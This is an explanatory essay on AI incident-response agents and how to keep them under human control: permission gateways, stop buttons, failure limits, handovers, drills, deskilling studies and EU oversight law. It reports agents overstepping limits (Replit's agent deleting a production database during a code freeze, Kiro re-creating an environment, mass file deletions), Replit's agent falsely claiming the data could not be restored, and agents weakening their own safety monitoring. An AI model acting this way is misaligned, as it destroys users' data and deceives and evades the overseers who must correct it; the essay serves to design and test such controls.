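An agent can save time even if it is not allowed to change anything. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google engineers ended incidents 10% sooner on average when they received an AI system's best guess at the cause than when they did not. Dashboards that assemble the evidence for each incident cut the time by about 44% where Google could use them, though the paper doesn't say how Google measured that reduction.

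Anthropic uses Claude as the first responder when its system for testing and releasing code fails. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a fix for an engineer to review and merge. Anthropic's starter kit for other teams gives the agent read-only access. The engineer says Claude doesn't always find the cause at first. His colleague Alex Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, says language models are superhuman at reading logs but struggle to tell causes from correlations. Both work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and neither reports how often Claude's diagnoses are wrong.

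Google's agent, AI Operator, carries out repairs by itself for minor incidents and asks an engineer to approve them for critical operations. An agent gains more freedom for a particular kind of incident only after it has matched the decisions of human experts often enough. Google has used AI Operator in thousands of incidents but doesn't publish its success rate.

Tane suggests a low-effort way to begin. A team picks its noisiest alert, gives an agent read access, and has it post its analysis before any engineer looks at the alert. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had not. The engineers should write down their own conclusion before they read the agent's, or the count will probably make the agent look better than it is.

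### Two deletions

In December 2025, an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, lasted about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that the tool had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relays that report and Amazon's denial that AI caused the outage.

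Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event extremely limited and said that no customer had asked about it. According to the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval. According to The Decoder, one employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

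The two explanations of the December event are compatible. Excessive permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. This is sensible whichever explanation matters more, because a company can control permissions much more reliably than an agent's choices.

In July 2025, an AI agent that Replit provides to build software for its customers deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. After the deletion, the agent told him that restoring the data was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. Replit did not dispute what its agent had done.

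The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. An explanation the model generated on request is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve how it restores old versions, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

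Similar reports have continued. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation against Claude Code. At that rate, more than 460 files a second, someone who noticed the deletion after ten seconds would already have lost over 4,600 files. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports the loss of a Swedish programme's final cut.

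### What the agent must not be able to change

Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to delete the database. A limit on an agent has to work even when the agent ignores it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

The agent needs its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who started it. It should not be able to change its limits, the records of its actions or the control that stops it. Google separates the agent that plans a repair from the program that carries it out, called a gateway. Every action must go through the gateway, which checks whether the action relates to an open incident, tests its likely effect and looks for other actions in progress. If the risk looks unusually high, the gateway requests an engineer's approval. For example, taking a data centre out of service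 might be safe at night but dangerous at peak demand.

Indirect routes need the same protection. An agent that can't edit its spending cap may be able to edit the file the gateway loads the cap from, or restart the server that stores the records. A team's list of what each control depends on should include these files and servers.

At Anthropic, Claude adds the lessons from each incident to a file and reads that file at the start of the next investigation. This can improve its work, but a wrong lesson could mislead it repeatedly. Letting an agent write notes seems reasonable as long as a person reviews them before they become standing instructions and the notes can't change the agent's permissions.

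### Freezing competing actions

An engineer who takes over must be able to stop the agent from working against her. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone across the whole company.

The freeze should take effect at the gateway, because AI Operator can start other agents, and a message sent to it might not reach them. The freeze should also cover ordinary playbooks, which can also undo the engineer's changes.

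Stopping an action halfway can also do damage. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database, an immediate stop could leave half the records in each. Designers should define a safe stopping point for every long action, and the screen should show which actions have stopped and which are still finishing. Like other human changes, the freeze needs a scope and an expiry. Freezing every agent in the company because one misjudged the login service could leave a real intrusion elsewhere without a response.

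### When to call a person

After each repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. It calls a person if it can't find the cause or the case falls outside its limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require automatic cut-offs to prevent runaway loops, but don't say how many repairs can fail before a person takes over.

Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right 70% of the time, and each repair works 70% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If the agent keeps the same diagnosis, the chance that it is right falls to 47% after one failed repair and 25% after two. The agent should do better if it uses new evidence to revise the diagnosis.

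Calling an engineer early is cheap by comparison. Suppose each repair takes five minutes, the outage costs $200 a minute and a needless call costs $100. Calling her after the first failed repair instead of the third brings her in ten minutes earlier. The next two repairs have a 38% chance of both failing, so the early call saves about $770 on average, while needless calls cost about $60. The agent can keep working while she logs in.

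A reasonable rule is to call a person after the first failed repair and withdraw the agent's permission to act after the second, or immediately if the service gets worse. The gateway should count the failed repairs, and a new diagnosis should not reset the count. Otherwise the agent could keep trying repairs indefinitely by producing new diagnoses.

This two-failure limit would sometimes stop an agent just before it succeeded. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code found the faulty service, made two useless configuration changes, and had a third change blocked. It then chose the right repair, restoring the previous version, with almost no time left. The limit would have prevented that repair. But an engineer who knew which service was faulty might have restored the previous version sooner.

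### A handover in order

The engineer needs a short account of what the agent did, what she can undo and what would show that the diagnosis is wrong. AI Operator posts its whole investigation history, which is useful for reference but may be too long to read during an outage. A persuasive summary isn't enough either. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso proposes recording, for every important choice, the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently, which gives the reader something to check. He illustrates the method mainly with his own projects, so its value in an emergency is still untested.

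In this invented example, a company has four login servers that read customer records from one disk, and the disk is failing:

1. At 2:10 a.m., failed logins rise from 0.1% to 12%. The agent sees that somebody installed an update at 2:05 and blames the update.
2. At 2:14 the agent removes the update. Three minutes later 12% of logins still fail, so the gateway counts one failed repair and calls the engineer.
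3. At 2:19 the agent decides that the servers are short of memory and restarts two of them. They can't reload the customer records from the disk, and failed logins rise to 31%.
4. At 2:22 the gateway withdraws the agent's permission to change anything and cancels its plan to restart the other two servers. The agent can still read logs and answer questions.
5. At 2:25 the engineer logs in, freezes all other automated changes to the login service, and reads the handover.

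| Part of the handover | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current state | 31% of logins fail. Two of four servers are down. No agent action is in progress |
| What the agent did | 2:14 removed the update. 2:19 restarted servers 1 and 2 |
| What can be undone | Reinstalling the update takes three minutes. It contains a security fix, which is now missing |
| What cannot be undone | The restarts signed out 4,000 customers, who must log in again |
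| Diagnosis | The servers are short of memory. Confidence is low |
| What would show it wrong | Normal memory use on servers 3 and 4, which also have failed logins |
| Not checked | The disk and the network |

The gateway fills in the first four rows from its own records and from tests of the restore function, because an agent can be wrong about what is reversible, as Replit's agent was. The agent writes the last three rows.

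6. At 2:27 the engineer checks memory use on servers 3 and 4. It is normal, so she rejects the diagnosis and looks at the items the agent had not checked. The disk is reporting errors.
7. At 2:33 she switches the servers to a copy of the records on another disk. By 2:38 failed logins are back to 0.1%.
8. At 2:41 she reinstalls the update to restore the security fix, and watches the login service for ten minutes.
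9. At 2:51 she ends the freeze for ordinary playbooks. The agent keeps only its permission to read data from the login service until the team has reviewed the incident.

The agent itself could have checked the memory at 2:19. The gateway could require the agent, before each repair, to name and look for the observation that would disprove its diagnosis. The memory check took the engineer a minute or two and would have prevented the restarts.

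## Testing the controls and keeping people able to use them

In the invented login incident, the freeze worked the first time, the engineer found the memory figures within two minutes, and a spare copy of the customer records existed. A company can only find out whether its own system would work as well by testing it, preferably before a real incident.

### Six tests in order

| Test | What to measure | What counts as failure |
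|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the responder without letting it act | What it would have done, and how much of that was wrong | Its mistakes would cost more than the team assumed when it automated the response, or it picks an account it must never touch |
| 2. Compare its choices with people's | How often they disagree, and who was right | The wrong side has the last word, given the cost of each error |
| 3. Inject faults | Whether it detects bad data, and what it does next | It keeps acting on bad data, passes a limit or never starts its fallback action |
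| 4. Seed wrong actions | The share that staff catch, and how long they take | The catch rate is too low to pay for the review, or staff notice too late |
| 5. Stop it under load | The time until the last action ends, and the actions completed meanwhile | New actions start after the command, or old ones run past the deadline |
| 6. Operate by hand | Time per case, mistakes and backlog | The backlog keeps growing, or staff lack the access or knowledge to do the work |

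All but the first two tests can hurt people, so a team should run them on test machines first and on a small part of the live system later.

For the first test, the playbook that locks laptops runs for a month with its last step disconnected and records each lock it would have made. At 110 alerts a day, that gives about 3,300 decisions, roughly 300 of them about real attacks. The record will overstate the number of locks, because an account that the playbook would have locked at nine stays open and may trigger ten more alerts by noon, so the team should count accounts instead of alerts. The test also can't show what happens after a lock, such as whether the help desk can cope.

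Analysts can then judge a sample of the same cases before they see the playbook's choices. Suppose they judge 200 cases and disagree with the playbook on 20, and later investigation finds that the analysts were right in seven of those. A team needs this figure, 35%, to decide whose choice should be final when they disagree. But with only 20 disagreements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. Narrowing that range to about seven points either way would take about 200 disagreements, or 2,000 cases at the same rate of disagreement. The team should also investigate a few cases where the analysts and the playbook agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

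Testers can use past incidents to choose which faults to inject. Log servers can stop sending data, a detector can give every login the same score, data can arrive an hour late, and an action can fail halfway. The test should reproduce the cause of a fault as well as its effect. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the faulty sensor, so they also left out the misleading alarms it would have triggered.

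A team can use fake requests to measure how often people who approve actions catch the bad ones. People who monitor a system need a different test because they don't receive requests. The team could lock a volunteer's laptop without cause, tell the volunteer not to phone the help desk, and time how long the analysts take to notice. It could also send a fake attack that the playbook ignores and see whether anyone notices that no laptop was locked.

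A stop command that has to join the same queue as the locks might take two seconds on a quiet afternoon but 90 seconds when 500 locks are waiting. If the playbook locks a laptop every two seconds, it will lock 45 more laptops during those 90 seconds, causing $9,000 of lost work. The team should test the stop command with the queue full of locks on test machines, then repeat the test with the normal login system switched off.

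For the last test, the team turns the playbook off for a shift and handles the alerts itself. About 4.6 alerts arrive each hour. An analyst who needs 20 minutes for each can handle three an hour, so one person would be about 13 cases behind after eight hours, while two would keep up. The team should also practice switching the playbook back on with a backlog waiting, because Amazon had no established procedure for that stage of its 2025 recovery.

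### Timing an intervention

In each drill, testers should record when the fault began, when somebody recognised it, when somebody gave the command, and when the last harmful action ended. The gaps between these are the time to notice, the time to decide and the time to take effect. Better alerts shorten only the time to notice. Written criteria for shutting a system down, which Knight Capital lacked, shorten the time to decide. Engineers can shorten the time to take effect by changing the control.

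Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 shows why it is useful to time detection, decision and reversal separately. Detection took three minutes, the decision took 21 and the reversal took one. Instant detection would therefore have shortened the 25-minute outage by only three minutes.

The total time staff take to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the response has to be shorter than the time in which the harm becomes serious. If a faulty playbook costs $6,000 a minute and the company could accept a loss of $20,000, staff have three minutes and 20 seconds. A team that takes four minutes to notice, six to decide and one and a half to stop the playbook would lose $69,000. Training is unlikely to close a gap that large, so this response needs an automatic limit. If the company could accept a loss of $100,000, the same team would have nearly 17 minutes and would stop the playbook in time.

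Average drill times can hide a failure. If a team takes ten minutes in nine drills and an hour in the tenth, its average is 15 minutes, but it has missed a 20-minute deadline once. The team should report its slowest time and the share of drills that missed the deadline.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify late notification and insufficient reaction time as process failures, separate from human failures such as fatigue and automation bias. This seems fair to the staff. If drills show that nobody could have acted in time, retraining or blaming the analyst on duty won't help.

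### How little a few drills prove

Suppose a team runs 60 drills and stops the playbook successfully every time. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 drills it gives 5%, close to the exact figure of 4.9%. A control that fails on average once in every 20 attempts would still have nearly a 5% chance of passing all 60 drills.

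| Drills in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 years |

A single failure in 60 drills raises the bound to about 8%. Running 60 monthly drills also takes five years, and by then the company will probably have replaced much of the software and many of the staff, so the early drills provide little evidence about the present system.

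Few teams can run 300 drills with people, but a computer can test the stop command 3,000 times overnight. If it never fails, the upper bound on the stop command's failure rate is 0.1% under the test conditions. The team can then save its human drills for the steps only people do: noticing a problem, deciding what to do and finding the right control.

Rehearsed drills overstate how well a team would handle real emergencies because they aren't a random sample of them. Staff know the date, they have read the instructions that morning, and the most experienced person tends to be on duty. Suppose a team fails in 1% of daytime incidents and 30% of night-time ones, and half of all incidents happen at night. Its overall failure rate is 15.5%. If the team holds 60 drills, all by day, it has a 55% chance of passing every one. If it held them at random hours, the chance would be about one in 24,000.

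Repeating one scenario with the same analyst has a similar effect, because by the tenth run her success mainly shows that she remembers the earlier ones. A better programme would choose the hour, the fault and the person on duty at random, and warn only those who need to know to keep the drill safe. Surprise drills disrupt sleep and erode some goodwill, but the company would still learn more from a dozen of them than from 60 rehearsals.

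### Evidence that skill declines

Bainbridge expected operators to lose their skill once a machine did the routine work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most discussed recent test of that idea. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

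The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in about the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

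The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Different patients or a faster pace could have lowered the detection rate. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, as saying there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

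A simple loss of unaided skill does not easily explain another figure in the paper. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The data fit two explanations. The patients may have changed, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already become worse through using it on other days.

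A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of polyps after they lost AI assistance. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven beginners, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the starting share.

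Six experienced doctors are too few to rule out a loss, and their result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The trials also measured different things. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, it may have more to do with attention than with forgotten skill, since doctors who expect to have help again soon may look less carefully without it.

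Other studies of colonoscopy are mildly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes a three-year Japanese study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors can also improve over three years for unrelated reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but compared only six people. A recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

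Pilots seem to retain their hands-on skills better than their ability to keep track of a flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these mental tasks, and a security analyst's job consists almost entirely of mental work of this kind.

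Software engineers who rely on AI may never acquire some skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The study covered a single session and measured learning rather than the decline of an established skill. But an engineer who learned a company's systems by watching an agent repair them could be badly prepared to repair them when the agent fails.

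### What practice can achieve

The clearest evidence on how often to practise comes from resuscitation training. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to short sessions every one, three, six or twelve months and tested them after a year. In the monthly group, 58% performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% in the three-, six- and twelve-month groups. Only 26 people completed the monthly schedule, against 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so those who finished it may have been the most motivated. The results may also not apply to diagnosing network faults, which is a far more complex task than chest compressions.

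Ordinary unaided work may not be enough to maintain performance. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, which is more manual practice than almost any automated workplace would offer, and their results still got worse. If the cause was reduced attention, showing them how many growths they found on days without AI might have helped more.

A security team could have analysts judge a random 5% of alerts after the playbook has acted, without seeing its verdict. At 110 alerts a day, this would cost about $550. Each member of a team of eight would see about 20 cases a month, including about two real attacks. The reviews would also show whether the detector had become less accurate. Holding the playbook back on those alerts would be more realistic practice, but waiting for a person would cost the company about $2,000 a day more than acting at once. Practising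 locking and unlocking machines in a monthly drill would be cheaper. Nobody has shown that 20 cases a month are enough, so the team should track how well its analysts do and adjust the number.

### Article 14 and the industrial guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used for hiring and some that help run power and water supplies. It probably doesn't cover a program that locks office laptops, but it is still a useful standard because few other laws describe in such detail what the person overseeing a system must be able to do.

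The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work.

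These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets the following dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
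| Intended for use by public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment also moved machinery to the part of the Act where requirements come mainly from the rules for each industry. A private company that installs a high-risk system in 2027, before the deadline, may not have to meet Article 14 unless it significantly changes the system's design.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no maximum time to intervene and no number of drills. It requires designers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment, teaching people about the bias did not reduce the number of events they missed. A working stop button could satisfy the article's stop-button requirement on paper even if staff needed 11 minutes to press it and had only three. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine objects that the Act assumes systems are designed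 in a way that makes oversight effective, and argues that the Act should require tests. A team could test against the definition from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which counts oversight as effective if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm.

Nine cyber security and law enforcement agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, have issued advice for factories, dams and power plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) tells operators to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether they have a good reason to use it, test it continuously, build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and include AI in their incident response plans. The guidance carries no penalties,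 but an insurer or a court might ask a company why it ignored the advice.

The guidance addresses the loss of skill more directly than Article 14 does. It warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose "valuable skills" for running equipment by hand. Its proposed remedy is staff education. The evidence from Poland and from Skitka's students suggests that education alone is too weak, and that operators should also run the equipment manually on a schedule. The guidance also notes that false alarms from AI can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators into further mistakes, which is a good reason to include a flood of false alarms among the injected faults.

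### Green's criticism of oversight rules

A rule that requires human oversight can make matters worse if the oversight doesn't work. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. A human signature creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the person who signed.

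For example, suppose a responder takes ten harmful actions a day and a company's board refuses to approve it. The company adds an analyst who must confirm every action and who catches 14% of the harmful ones, about the same share as Anthropic's testers. If the board then approves the responder because a person is in charge, the analyst will stop 1.4 harmful actions a day, but the other 8.6 will happen only because adding the analyst won the board's approval. The analyst will also be on record as having confirmed any action that causes a scandal.

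Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case through democratic institutions. He accepts that better forms of oversight might succeed, and considers it an open empirical question.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that people often miss errors and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. But they define oversight more broadly than one person approving outputs, and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice accuracy falling over many reports and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might order the retraining if the developer didn't act.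 Green's evidence that individual reviewers are weak applies much less to the developer and the compliance officer, who work from aggregate data and have days to think. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly separates auditing an AI agent afterwards from monitoring and steering it while it works.

This reply shows that Green's case against oversight doesn't hold in every case, but it doesn't establish that layered oversight works. The framework came out of a research seminar, and its hospital example is an illustration rather than an experiment. Adding layers can also give each person a reason to rely on the others, as the failure of second reviewers suggests.

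The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use. That seems right for actions nobody can undo, and for governments, whose citizens can't switch to another provider. It seems too strict for a playbook that locks a laptop for an hour, because the company can start with a low cap, measure the results and withdraw the playbook if they are bad. Waiting for public review of every such playbook would also leave the company exposed to attack. In both cases, though, whoever says that a person will catch the mistakes should have to prove it.

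### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor can learn a lot from a few records:

- The log of the silent run, with every disagreement between the responder and the analysts, and who was right.
- The times to notice, decide and take effect for every drill, including the slowest, next to the time in which harm becomes serious.
- The number of drills and failures, how many drills were unannounced or at night, and what has changed in the system since.
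- The reviewers' catch rate on seeded errors, with the number of cases behind it.
- The number of actions the responder completed after a stop command under full load.
- The results of staff working without the automation, now and a year ago.
- At least one response that the organisation restricted or withdrew because it failed a test.
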